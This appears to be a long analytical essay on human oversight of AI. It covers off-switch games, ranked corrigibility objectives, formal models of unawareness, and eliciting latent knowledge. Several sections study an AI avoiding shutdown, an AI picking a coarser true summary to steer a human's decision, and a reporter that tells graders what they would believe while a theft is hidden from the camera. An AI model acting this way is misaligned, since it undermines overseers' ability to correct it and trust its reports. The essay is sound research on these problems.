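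If the human can see the full version number, the best joint policy is for the AI to run type A without asking and wait only with type B, while she allows the code on 1.1 and 2.0 and stops it on 1.0. The payoffs add up to 2 for type A and 6 for type B, so the expected payoff is 8/6, or 4/3. Her extra information raises the expected payoff, but the AI waits half as often as before.

If the AI always waited for this better-informed human, she would stop the code on 1.0 and allow it on the other two versions, for an expected payoff of 7/6. The full version number would still be worth more to her than "1.x", but requiring the AI to always wait would lower her expected payoff by 1/6.

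What if the AI can also say which type of code it has written? This is simple to work out from the same payoffs.

| Human sees | AI cannot report the code type | AI reports the code type |
|---|---|---|
| "1.x" or "2.x" | 1 (AI always waits) | 1 (AI always waits) |
| Full version number | 4/3 (AI waits only with type B) | 5/3 (AI always waits) |

If the human sees the full version number, the AI's report on its code gives her the rest of the information she needs, and she makes no mistakes. If she sees only "1.x", the report doesn't help her. Each type of code is good on one version and worse on the other, so she stops the AI whichever type it names. The report is complete and honest, but nothing the AI says about its code can tell her whether the version is 1.0 or 1.1.

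So how often an AI waits is a poor measure of how well a human oversees it. The AI always waits in three of these four cases, including the two with the lowest payoff. When the human sees only "1.x", the AI is right to leave every decision to her, but she will still stop every good run on 1.0 and 1.1.

### Waiting as a message

The AI waits less in these examples because the human can learn something from the fact that it waited. In the File Deletion Game, a human who knows the AI's policy can infer from the wait that the code is modern. In the variant with full version numbers, she can infer that the code is type B. Garber and colleagues call this implicit communication, and it can give her one bit of information about what the AI has seen.

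In the payoff tables, the human chooses by row and cannot see the column. If the AI waits in two columns without telling her which one she is in, she has to give the same answers in both. For the columns to be treated differently, the AI must act or switch itself off in one of them instead of waiting.

A finer view lets the human divide the rows in new ways, which makes new combinations of outcomes possible. Once she can tell 1.0 from 1.1, the two players can run the code in every state except the one worth −5, which they could not do when she saw only "1.x". But this requires the AI to run type A everywhere, including on 1.0, where she would otherwise stop it. An optimal pair uses the best combination available, which need not involve more waiting than before.

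A finer summary sometimes makes the AI more willing to wait. In another of their examples, an AI may try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, at the risk of adding new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and the bugs are equally likely to be few, some or many. Fixing few, some or many bugs is worth +2, +3 or +4 to a novice, and −4, −1 or +2 to an expert. If the AI can tell all three levels apart, it waits when there are few or some bugs and acts at once when there are many, and the outcome is right in every state (expected payoff 11/6). If the AI itself has only coarse categories and can't tell "some" from "many", it does best to act at once on both and wait only when there are few (10/6).

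### A larger vocabulary for the AI

Adding words to the AI's vocabulary can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues prove this with a game in which the AI sees one of three cases, two rare and one routine, and the human sees one of four situations. Each rare case has probability $p$, and each situation has probability 1/4. The entries below are payoffs multiplied by the probability of the case, so the expected payoff is one quarter of the sum of the entries where the action goes ahead.

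| Human's situation | First rare case | Second rare case | Routine case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

With only one word, the AI can't tell the human anything. It always waits, and she allows the action only in situation 4, which gives 30/4 = 7.5. Handling the routine case alone would give slightly less, 29.5/4.

With two words, the AI does best by using one for each rare case. The human then allows the action in situations 1 and 4 in the first rare case and in situations 2 and 4 in the second, for a total of 30. The AI has no word left for the routine case, so it acts there without asking, which adds 9.5. The expected payoff is 39.5/4, and the AI waits with probability only $2p$. If each rare case has a probability of 1%, the AI waits 2% of the time with the extra word, whereas it always waited without it.

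With three words, it has one for each case. It always waits again, and the payoff is 41.5/4.

I changed one number in this example, from +1 in the original proof to +1.5 in the table. With +1, an AI with two words can always wait, using the same word for the routine case and one of the rare ones, and earn 39/4. The policy that waits less also earns 39/4, so the original example does not show that the AI has to wait less. Any entry between 1 and 2 breaks the tie and keeps the rest of the pattern, so the proposition is true.

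The drop to 2% is less alarming than it looks. The AI uses its few words for the rare cases with high stakes and handles the routine one itself, which is how many people would want an assistant to use their attention. It also gains very little by not waiting, since with two words the expected payoff is 9.875, compared with 9.75 if it always waited.

What the human can tell the AI also affects how often it waits. In another example, she can send the AI one bit about her situation before it moves. The AI waits 40% of the time with the bit and 20% without it. In the other 20% of cases, the AI without the bit switches itself off because it can't rule out a loss of 30. So an AI that waits less does not always act more on its own.

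### How much depends on the assumptions?

The game assumes that both players know its structure. To play optimally, each must also choose a policy with the other's in mind, which is hard. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair of policies reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They also cite experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps about each other's choices.

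They therefore also study a human who goes only by her own observation and infers nothing from the fact that the AI waited. The surprising effects remain, because she makes the same choices in the examples with the version numbers and the programmer. However, more information can now make her worse off.

Suppose the human is in one of three situations and the AI sees one of two cases, with every combination equally likely. In the first situation, the action is worth +1 in both cases; in the second, +2 in one case and −3 in the other; in the third, −4 in both. If she knows her exact situation, she allows the action only in the first. The AI then always waits for her, and the expected payoff is 1/3. If she can tell only whether she is in the third situation, she allows the action in the other two, where it is worth 1/4 on average. The AI then switches itself off whenever it sees the case that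 could bring −3, and the expected payoff rises to 1/2. The coarser view is better for her because she now allows the action when it is worth +2, and the AI avoids the −3 by switching itself off. A human who understood the AI's policy would get 1/2 with either view.

Garber and colleagues point out that an AI could therefore have a reason to give such a human the less informative view. Even an AI that never lies may choose the coarser of two true summaries because it expects her to misuse the finer one.

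Some of the other assumptions favour waiting. Asking the human carries no penalty in the game, but real questions take time. In the example with "1.x", the AI would stop waiting with type A if each question lowered the payoff by more than 1/3. The game also lasts one round, so the AI loses nothing later by being switched off. Garber and colleagues expect that repeated play may add new reasons to avoid shutdown.

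The most generous assumption is that the AI and the human share payoffs. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that the off-switch results require an AI that already tries to maximize the human's utility, which nobody yet knows how to build. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI may not value learning people's preferences, or may doubt that it would learn them by waiting. Even with shared payoffs, an AI that avoids shutdown to maximize them may be acting against the human's wishes if the payoffs leave out part of what she cares about.

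Garber and colleagues show that waiting can fall when information improves, but they also leave open how common such situations are in practice. The payoffs in the vocabulary game look contrived to me, and they are balanced finely enough to produce the original tie. The File Deletion Game is easier to believe because it needs only an AI and a human who each know something the other doesn't and have no way to share it.

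### Putting deference first

If information has such irregular effects on an AI's reasons to wait, a designer could make waiting a separate objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an AI with five objectives, in strict order of priority: wait for the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task well. The AI maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5 > 0$ far enough apart that a lower objective can't outweigh a higher one.

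The first objective scores +1 if the AI waits and −1 if it acts or switches itself off, so not waiting costs $2\alpha_1$. Nayebi requires that

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible size of the task payoff. Doubling both sides shows what the condition does. By not waiting, the AI could gain at most $2\alpha_3$ in truthfulness, $\alpha_4$ in avoiding irreversible effects and $2B\alpha_5$ on the task, and together these are worth less than the $2\alpha_1$ it would lose. So every optimal policy waits, whatever the human and the AI have observed. Nayebi presents this as an answer to the irregular effects that Garber and colleagues found.

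Always waiting gives up whatever the AI could have gained for the human by acting alone. In the File Deletion Game, the expected payoff falls from 7/4 to 1, and in the variant with full version numbers it falls from 4/3 to 7/6. Where she sees only "1.x", the payoff stays the same because the AI was already waiting every time. Always waiting also loses nothing if the AI can report everything it has observed.

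In return, a finer view never leaves the human worse off if the AI always waits. She learns nothing from its waiting, and she alone decides whether the action goes ahead, so Blackwell's theorem for a single decision maker applies. In the example where the simpler human did better with the vaguer view, she gets 1/3 with the exact view and 1/6 with the vague one when the AI always waits.

The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. Nayebi's theorem for repeated play, as stated in 2025, assumes that three safety margins are each larger than $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $B_{\max}$ is the sum $\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$. One of these margins is at most $\alpha_4$, and $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$, so the assumption can hold only if $8\gamma < 1-\gamma$, which means $\gamma$ is below 1/9. A reward one step ahead would then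 count for less than a ninth as much as an immediate one, and few useful agents could plan that way.

Ranking the objectives also doesn't help when the vocabulary is too small. The AI meets Nayebi's standard of truthfulness if every sentence it utters is true, so it can meet the standard by saying "1.x" or by staying silent. The task objective still gives it a reason to pick the most useful true message available, but it can't pick one that the human has no words for. Hudson's proposal has a similar gap. It rewards an AI that accepts a shutdown request as if it had refused, plus a small bonus. This doesn't require shared payoffs, but it relies on the AI's original goal to keep the human well enough informed.

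Nayebi proves that an AI can meet the criteria for accepting human control and still do harm on average. To rule this out, he assumes a vigilant human, who switches the AI off whenever its action looks worse than stopping, given what she observes, the AI's message and its move. The expected payoff is then at least zero, provided that stopping is harmless on average. But someone who reads "1.x" can be vigilant in this sense only if she knows that it includes a version on which the code crashes.

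## What happens when the human lacks a concept for the danger?

The cap on a human's loss from a coarse summary holds only if she knows what each description covers. Suppose that in the earlier server job, the loss from corrupted backups rises from 100 to 1,000, and the AI can report only "on track" or "delayed". Two managers read "on track". One knows that this includes nights when the backups are corrupted, while the other has never heard of a backup that looks normal but can't be restored.

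The "on track" cell now has gains of 6 and harms of 50. The first manager stops the job and forgoes the 6. The second thinks every on-track night is worth 10, so she lets the job continue and gets 6 − 50 = −44. Someone who could see the state would have got 6, which is 50 more than the second manager got.

| Cost of corrupted backups | Loss of the manager who knows | Loss of the manager who doesn't |
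|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 6 | 5,000 |

When the cost is 100, the missing concept makes no difference, because both managers let the job continue. At higher costs, the first manager loses at most 6, while the second continues because she can't conceive of the harms, and loses all of $N$, which has no cap. Missing the concept of a benefit is less dangerous, because she may then stop when she should continue, but she would lose at most $P$.

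The second manager could learn from experience without having the concept. One on-track night in thirteen ends in disaster, and after a few disasters she would stop trusting the phrase. But she would have a 45% chance of seeing no disaster in her first ten on-track nights. If the danger struck on one on-track night in a thousand, she would have a 69% chance of seeing no disaster in 365 of them. Learning this way also fails when the harm is irreversible, because she learns only after the harm is done.

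### Vocabularies as state spaces

It has never occurred to the second manager to ask whether the backups are corrupted, and she could not put the question into words. She is therefore unaware of the danger rather than uncertain about it. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) models this with several state spaces instead of one, each describing the world in its own vocabulary. The spaces are ordered by how much they can express. This order forms a *lattice*, which means that for any two vocabularies there is a smallest one that contains both and a largest one contained in both.

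Suppose the damage on delayed nights is also silent corruption. Two facts then describe the server job: whether it is on track and whether it is corrupting data, so there are four spaces.

| Vocabulary | States |
|---|---|
| Timing and corruption | On track and sound; on track and corrupted; delayed and sound; delayed and corrupted |
| Timing only | On track; delayed |
| Corruption only | Sound; corrupted |
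| Neither | One blank state |

A *projection* maps each state in a richer space to a state in a poorer one by dropping whatever the poorer vocabulary can't express. The projection to the timing vocabulary maps both "on track and sound" and "on track and corrupted" to "on track". Summaries drop information in this way, so the model must include something more to distinguish the two managers.

The two managers differ in which states they consider possible. Suppose the job is on track but corrupted. The manager who knows that jobs can be corrupted reads "on track" as a cell containing two possible states, "on track and sound" and "on track and corrupted". The unaware manager reads it as a single state in the timing space, and therefore as a complete description of the job.

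In this model, an *event* is a set of states in one space together with every richer description of those states. The event "corrupted" contains the state "corrupted" and also "on track and corrupted" and "delayed and corrupted". Its negation contains the three corresponding states with "sound". The timing space's "on track" belongs to neither because it describes only timing. A person *knows* an event if it contains every state she considers possible. She is *unaware* of it if she doesn't know it and also doesn't know that she doesn't know it. The first manager doesn't know whether there is corruption, but she knows that she doesn't know. The second manager doesn't know that she doesn't know, so she is unaware of it.

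Heifetz and colleagues prove that a person in this model never knows anything false. The unaware manager is right about everything she can express, yet she lets the job continue every night. With the numbers above, she loses 50 from on-track nights and 3 from delayed nights, for a total of 53. The aware manager stops the job every night and loses 7.2.

In the model, "continuing is worth 10" is not an event, so she can neither know it nor be mistaken about it, even though she seems wrong to think it. If it were an event and contained the timing space's "on track", it would also have to contain "on track and corrupted", where continuing is worth −1,000. Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, notes the same feature in an example about the value of a firm. The claim that unaware people hold no false beliefs therefore covers only the facts in a report, not what the reader takes those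 facts to be worth.

Unawareness also differs from certainty that a danger is absent, although both would lead the manager to continue. Schipper describes a test that distinguishes them by offering her bets whose prizes depend on whether the data are corrupted. If she is certain the data are sound, only the prize for sound data affects her choice. If she is unaware of corruption, neither prize does. The test is hard to carry out because explaining the bets may teach her the concept. Schipper acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a buyer who becomes aware of new risks by reading a contract's fine print.

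### Can an ordinary state space describe unawareness?

Using several spaces is a complication, and the main argument for it is a theorem that Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini published in 1998 under the title *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*. They start from three assumptions:

- If a person is unaware of something, she doesn't know it and doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- She never knows that she is unaware of a particular thing.
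- If she is unaware of something, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

A standard model has one space of states, and every statement is either true or false in each state. In such a model, these assumptions imply that a person who knows whatever is true in every state can't be unaware of anything. Suppose the manager is unaware of corruption. By the third assumption, she is also unaware of her unawareness. By the first, she then doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of corruption. But by the second, "she doesn't know that she is unaware of corruption" is true in every state, so she does know it, which is a contradiction. Under a weaker assumption about what she knows, it still follows that a person who knows anything at all is aware of everything.

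The last step fails in the lattice because "She doesn't know that she is unaware of corruption" is a statement about corruption, so it is true only in states whose vocabulary includes corruption. The vocabulary of the unaware manager's state, "on track", doesn't include it, so she doesn't know the statement.

Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the theorem but deny that it rules out unawareness in standard models. Some states in a model represent situations that the modeller wants to describe, while others only represent what a person considers possible. For example, a model of people who wrongly think each other irrational has to include states with irrational people in them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini require their three assumptions to hold in both kinds of state, but argue for them only in the first kind. Fritz and Lederman construct a standard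 model with three states. In the state that represents the real situation, all three assumptions hold and the person is unaware of something.

They then prove their own impossibility result, which this reply can't answer. Suppose that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of A and of B, and that anyone aware of a statement's negation is aware of the statement. In a standard model, someone aware of one event is then aware of everything. The event is the same set of states as "that event and something trivially true", so she is aware of the trivial truth. The trivial truth is the negation of a contradiction, so she is aware of the contradiction too. The contradiction is the same set of states as "a contradiction and the data are corrupted", so she is also aware of corruption.

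Whether to accept the assumption about "A and B" depends on what awareness means. Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process a sentence about it. They argue that the assumption fails for the first two if logically equivalent sentences have the same content. For example, someone without the concept of a black hole can still conceive of there being a sheep and no sheep. Yet "there is a sheep and no sheep" is logically equivalent to "there is a black hole and no black hole", because neither is true in any state.

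Their own model represents awareness by dividing a single state space into cells, and a person can conceive only of events made up of whole cells. The manager's cells are the on-track nights and the delayed nights. "Corrupted" covers part of each, so she can't conceive of it. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, find a similarly small gap between the lattice and older logics of knowledge. They trace the differences mainly to which statements count as valid and to a third truth value, "undefined". They also show that, under one notion of validity, ruling out the third value gives back the standard logic of knowledge. Both sides therefore agree that the manager can be in this condition, and they disagree about how to formalize it.

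For a shutdown decision, the distinction between inattention and lacking a concept matters more than the choice of formalism. Fritz and Lederman illustrate inattention with the Sherlock Holmes story in which a police inspector overlooks that a dog did nothing in the night. Holmes only needs to mention it, because the inspector already understands what it means for a dog to do nothing. Likewise, a manager who knows about silent corruption but has forgotten it tonight only needs a reminder, while a manager without the concept needs an explanation, which she must understand before the time to stop the job runs out.

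### Agreement and dialogue

Two people who share a vocabulary have strong guarantees of reaching agreement through discussion. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. *Common knowledge* means that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two people with the same priors can reach this agreement by taking turns announcing their probabilities and revising them after each announcement. If each has finitely many possible observations, they agree after finitely many rounds.

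In one example, there are four equally likely situations, numbered 1 to 4, and the server job will finish by eight o'clock only in situations 1 and 4. The AI can tell only whether the situation is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4. The manager can tell only whether it is 4. The true situation is 1. The AI announces that the probability of the job finishing by eight is 1/2. The manager learns nothing from this, because the AI would say the same in any situation. She announces 1/3, so the AI learns that the situation is not 4. The AI says 1/2 again. If it had been considering situations 3 and 4, it would now know that the situation was 3 and say 0, so the manager learns that the situation is 1 or 2. She changes her probability to 1/2, and they agree.

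This dialogue works because the manager can list in advance every situation the AI might be reporting on. Now suppose the job is on track but corrupted, and the manager has only the timing vocabulary. She asks whether the job is on track, and the AI says yes. She asks whether it might be delayed, and it says no. She can also ask how sure the AI is, and whether it knows that she knows. Their answers match on every question she can express, and each knows that they match. She lets the job continue and loses 1,000.

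Comparing the human's and the AI's verdicts could expose the gap that comparing their facts does not. If the AI knew her payoffs, it would value continuing at −1,000 while she values it at +10. Such a wide disagreement, when they agree on the facts, would suggest that one of them is leaving something out. But in the off-switch game, the AI waits because it is unsure of her payoffs.

The AI may also draw the wrong conclusion from her permission. If it assumes that she knows what "on track" covers, it will infer that she lets it continue because the gain of 6 outweighs the expected harm. Since corruption has a probability of 0.05, the AI will conclude that the harm to her if it happens is less than 120, when it is actually 1,000. In the original game, the AI could learn about what she wants from her decision, but here her decision misleads it, even though neither of them has said anything false.

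Disagreement about value can persist in other ways too. Under standard assumptions, two rational people can't both expect to gain from a purely speculative trade when each knows that the other is willing, because the other's willingness is evidence that the deal is bad. Heifetz and colleagues show how unawareness changes this. The owner of a firm knows that a lawsuit might lower its value from 100 to 90, but is unaware that an innovation might raise it to 110. The buyer knows about the possible innovation but is unaware of the lawsuit. At a price of 100, both strictly prefer to trade, because the buyer thinks the firm is worth 100 or 110 and the owner thinks it is worth 90 or 100. Each also thinks the other values the firm at exactly 100, so the other's willingness gives no reason for suspicion.

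*Unawareness, Beliefs, and Speculative Trade*, a 2013 paper by the same three economists, adds probabilities to the model. Speculative trade can now occur in some states even with a common prior. But the two parties still can't be commonly certain that both strictly prefer to trade, and a version of Aumann's agreement theorem also holds. In the example, the buyer believes the owner is indifferent, so there is no common certainty that both strictly prefer to trade. The agreement theorem doesn't protect the manager, because nobody can be certain of an event she can't conceive of. The theorem therefore covers only the questions on which she and the AI already agreed.

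Dialogue can reveal a danger that neither person has a concept for, if each has part of the vocabulary. Rathke (2025), in *A representation theorem for events within lattice structures of state-spaces*, gives an abstract example that fits a backup which may be intact, silently corrupted or missing. Suppose the manager can say only whether the backup file is there, which it is if the backup is intact or corrupted. An auditor can say only whether a test restore works, which it does only if the backup is intact. If the file is there but the restore doesn't work, the backup must be corrupted. Expressing that takes a richer vocabulary than either person has, so someone has to combine the two reports and work out what they imply.

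### Why silence stops being informative

So far the AI has not been trying to hide anything. Suppose instead that a contractor runs the AI and gets paid only if the job finishes. He can withhold the result of a backup test but can't forge it. In separate 1981 papers, Grossman and Milgrom explained why someone in his position normally ends up disclosing everything.

The manager who knows about corruption stops an on-track job unless she sees proof that the backups are sound, because without proof the harms of 50 outweigh the gains of 6. The contractor therefore shows her the test on nights when the backups are sound. When he shows her nothing, she infers that they are corrupted, so she learns as much as she would from seeing the test.

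*Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2018) gives the general argument for a seller whose product can have many grades of quality. A seller with the best grade proves it to get the best price. Silence then means the second grade or worse, so a seller with the second grade proves it too, and so on down to the lowest grade. The buyer has to know that the seller knows the grade and can prove it, because otherwise a silent seller might be uninformed.

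The manager who has no concept of silent corruption doesn't notice that a test result is missing. She reads "on track" and lets the job continue, so the contractor doesn't need to show her the result even when it is good. He also has a reason to withhold it. In the model of Heifetz and colleagues, anyone who is aware of an event is also aware of its negation, so a report that says "no silent corruption found" would make her aware that there could be some, and she would ask why the next time he left that line out.

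Halpern and Piermont study partial awareness, a condition between these two. Their buyer has heard of quantum computers and knows that some property sets them apart from ordinary ones, but can't say what it is. A partially aware manager might likewise know that something separates the good on-track nights from the bad ones without knowing that it is corruption. If she also knows that the contractor understands the difference, she can restore full disclosure by refusing to continue until he explains it and proves that tonight is a good night.

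If the manager isn't sure how much the contractor understands, his silence may be innocent. Under ordinary uncertainty, a contract could still protect her, for example by making him pay if the backups are corrupted. A partially aware manager can't write that clause because she can't state the condition. Halpern and Piermont point out that she may still be able to refer to it indirectly. If she has heard that another office lost its archive last spring, for example, she can make the contractor liable for "whatever happened there" without knowing what it was. They also suggest that laws against deliberate concealment help people who could not have named the problem in advance. Such a law can deter the contractor from hiding a danger that matters to a shutdown decision, but compensation can't restore an archive that has already been lost.

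### Knowing that something is missing

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's second assumption is that nobody knows they are unaware of a particular thing. For example, it would be odd to say "I have never thought of silent corruption". But a person can know that there is something she has never thought of, and Halpern and Piermont express this with a logic that can refer to "some property" without naming it. Fritz and Lederman give a small model of a person who knows that she is unaware of something without knowing what it is.

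This general knowledge can restore the cap on the manager's loss. Suppose she allows that "on track" might hide a problem she has no word for, and guesses that such a problem would cost her 1,000. If she gives it a probability $q$, continuing is worth $10(1-q)-1000q$, so she stops when $q$ is above about 1%. The true probability, given "on track", is one in thirteen, or about 7.7%. If her guess is anywhere near that, she stops the job and loses only the 6.

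But she has little to base $q$ on. If she guesses one in a thousand, she expects to gain about 9 and lets the job continue, and her average loss is 50 again. If she makes $q$ large to be safe, she has to do the same for "delayed" and every other description, since she doesn't know which of them hides the problem. She then stops the AI every night, whatever it reports, and the reports are worth nothing to her. Without the missing concept, she can suspect that her descriptions may be unsafe, but she can't tell on which nights.

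### Revising beliefs after learning the concept

Suppose someone now explains silent corruption to the manager. She has to add a possibility that her old beliefs did not contain. Bayesian updating, the usual rule for changing one's mind, doesn't cover this, because it only removes possibilities that the evidence has ruled out and scales up the rest in proportion.

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this case in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013). When the human learns of new possibilities, she lowers the probabilities of the old ones proportionally, so their odds against each other stay the same. The rule is called "reverse" because if she later ruled out the new possibilities, ordinary Bayesian updating would return her to her original beliefs.

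We can apply it to the earlier example of a manager who already knew that a delayed job could do damage and lacked only the concept of corrupted backups. She recognised three states, "on track", "delayed but harmless" and "delayed and damaging", and gave them probabilities in the ratio 60 : 30 : 5. After the explanation, she adds "on track, backups corrupted" with some probability $\varepsilon$ and keeps the ratio among the other three. If she sets $\varepsilon$ at 5%, her probabilities become 60%, 30%, 5% and 5%, which are the true ones.

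But the 5% doesn't come from reverse Bayesianism, which fixes the ratios among the probabilities of the old states and leaves the probability of the new one open. The shutdown decision depends on that new probability, $\varepsilon$. With a harm of 1,000, she should stop an on-track job if $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.6% and let it continue if it is below. She has to get $\varepsilon$ from another source, such as records of past failures or the AI's own estimate.

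Keeping the old ratios can also be a mistake. Suppose she learns that corruption happens when the job skips its checks to finish on time. Some of the nights she had counted as good on-track nights were then probably corrupted. She should lower the probability of a sound on-track night relative to a harmless delay, but the rule keeps the ratio at two to one. When an old state turns out to consist of several finer ones, Karni and Vierø's theory preserves the odds between the old states as wholes. If 65% of past nights were on track, she would keep the 65% and divide it between sound and corrupted nights. The theory again doesn't specify how to divide it.

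She also has to decide how bad silent corruption would be for her. The off-switch game assumes that a human who understands the proposed action can tell whether she wants it. A manager who learned of the danger ten minutes ago may understand the words but not know whether the harm to her from losing the backups would be 100, in which case she should let the job continue, or 1,000, in which case she should stop it.

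## Can an AI's internal concepts be translated into human ones?

The manager who had never heard of silent corruption had to learn the concept and decide how much the danger mattered to her before the job finished. A translation into words she already knows might spare her both steps. She can ask "Could we restore every file from these backups tomorrow?" without knowing what silent corruption is, and an honest "no" would be reason enough to stop the job.

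To give that answer, the AI needs to connect her words to its own model of the server. *Ontology identification* is the task of finding which parts of an AI's model, if any, correspond to the things people care about. An engineer who designs a model by hand knows what each part stands for, but a neural network learns its model from data and stores it in many unlabelled numbers, so there may be no single part that stands for "backup".

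### Carrying values from an old model to a new one

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early proposal for dealing with an AI that changes its ontology. De Blanc imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, in which case it can no longer use its goal to decide which states to prefer.

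De Blanc describes each model as a finite set of states. When the agent acts, the model moves to a next state with a certain probability, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. A map $\phi$ assigns to each state in the new model a probability distribution over the states in the old one, and a second map $\psi$ goes the other way.

The two maps should let each model stand in for the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the new state into old states, apply the old model's prediction, and translate the result back. This should match the new model's own prediction as closely as possible. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same observations. So the method chooses $\phi$ and $\psi$ to minimize

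$$\sum_x \Bigl[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)\Bigr]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi).$$

Here $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ contain the old and new models' transition probabilities for action $x$, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ contain their observation probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. (The printed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which the sizes of the matrices don't allow, so the version here follows the paper's description in words.) Finally, each new state gets the average value of the old states that $\phi$ assigns to it.

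In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best map that de Blanc found sends each new end to the matching old end and splits the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still values only the right-hand end, as one would hope.

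The method can go wrong when new states behave alike but differ in value. Suppose the AI's old model of the server job has two states, "on track" and "delayed", and its new model splits "on track" into two states, one where the backups are sound and one where they aren't. In both models, the job never changes state, and the AI observes only whether the job is on schedule.

| New state | Observation | Old state under $\phi$ | Value carried over | Value to someone who understands |
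|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track and sound | On schedule | On track | +10 | +10 |
| On track, backups corrupted | On schedule | On track | +10 | −1,000 |
| Delayed | Behind schedule | Delayed | +4 | +4 |

The best map merges the two on-track states. It leaves a mismatch of 2 bits because the reverse map has to guess from "on track", at even odds, whether the backups are sound. No other map has a smaller mismatch. The AI now has the concept of corruption but attaches no harm to it, so it will let the job continue, as the unaware manager did. No choice of $\phi$ could have prevented this, because no average of +10 and +4 can equal −1,000.

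When $\phi$ assigns each new state to one old state, it is a summary that groups the new states into cells, one per old state. The formula compares only how states behave, so a cell can mix good and bad states. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large ontologies.

### Training a reporter

This method needs tables of states and probabilities, which nobody has for a learned network. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) therefore consider training another component to translate.

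In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor inside the AI takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The AI carries out plans whose predicted videos look good to people. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video still looks perfect. But the predictor would be unlikely to predict that video correctly unless its computation somehow reflected the tampering. So the researchers add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

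Training the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label with certainty may not make it answer correctly in harder ones, because two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* works out the value of each human concept from the predictor's state. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video, and reports what a person would conclude from them.

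| Is the diamond in the vault? | Diamond safe | Obvious theft | Theft hidden from the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Yes | No | No |
| Human simulator | Yes | No | Yes |

The training data cover only the first two situations, because people can't label a theft they can't detect. Both reporters get a perfect score, so the score can't be used to choose between them. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

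Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training may produce an AI that answers as its grader would, instead of reporting what it believes. This can happen even if the grader makes no mistakes during training, provided that the grader would make some in other conditions and the training method has no preference among AIs that always get the best possible score in training. If the grader makes mistakes in training that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that scores as well as possible in all conditions will answer this way.

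The theorem shows that a bad outcome is possible after perfect feedback, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't cover methods that examine the AI's internal activity, such as training another model to describe that activity in words. But the difficulty it describes doesn't depend on the AI having concepts that humans lack, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

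Even the honest AI in this theorem could mislead someone deciding about shutdown. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable. On an on-track night, the backups are probably sound, so unless the AI knows something more specific, its honest answer to "Are the backups sound?" is "yes", even when the small risk of corruption is reason enough for the manager to stop the job. To learn about that risk, she would have to ask how probable corruption is.

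### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues consider a series of training methods that might favour the direct translator, and look for a case in which each would fail. In one method, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the videos with what she knows she did. A reporter that copies an ordinary observer would make mistakes on these videos. But a reporter that reasoned as well as possible with human concepts would see through any trick a person could devise. It would still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no human knows.

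AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training an AI to predict something may take far less computation than training one to explain it. People could also reason with the AI's own model, but in the worst case no part of that model represents "diamond", so people would still need a translation into human concepts.

The report then considers penalizing the human simulator for how it computes its answers. A penalty on complexity seems to help only while the simulator is more complex than the direct translator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary may have to grow with the AI's model until it is larger than the model of human reasoning, which has a fixed size.

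Another penalty pushes the reporter to answer early. The predictor computes the theft of the diamond before it computes whether the camera will later show any trace of it, so the reporter might report the theft itself. This fails if the thief rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter can then save time by answering "yes" based on what people will believe.

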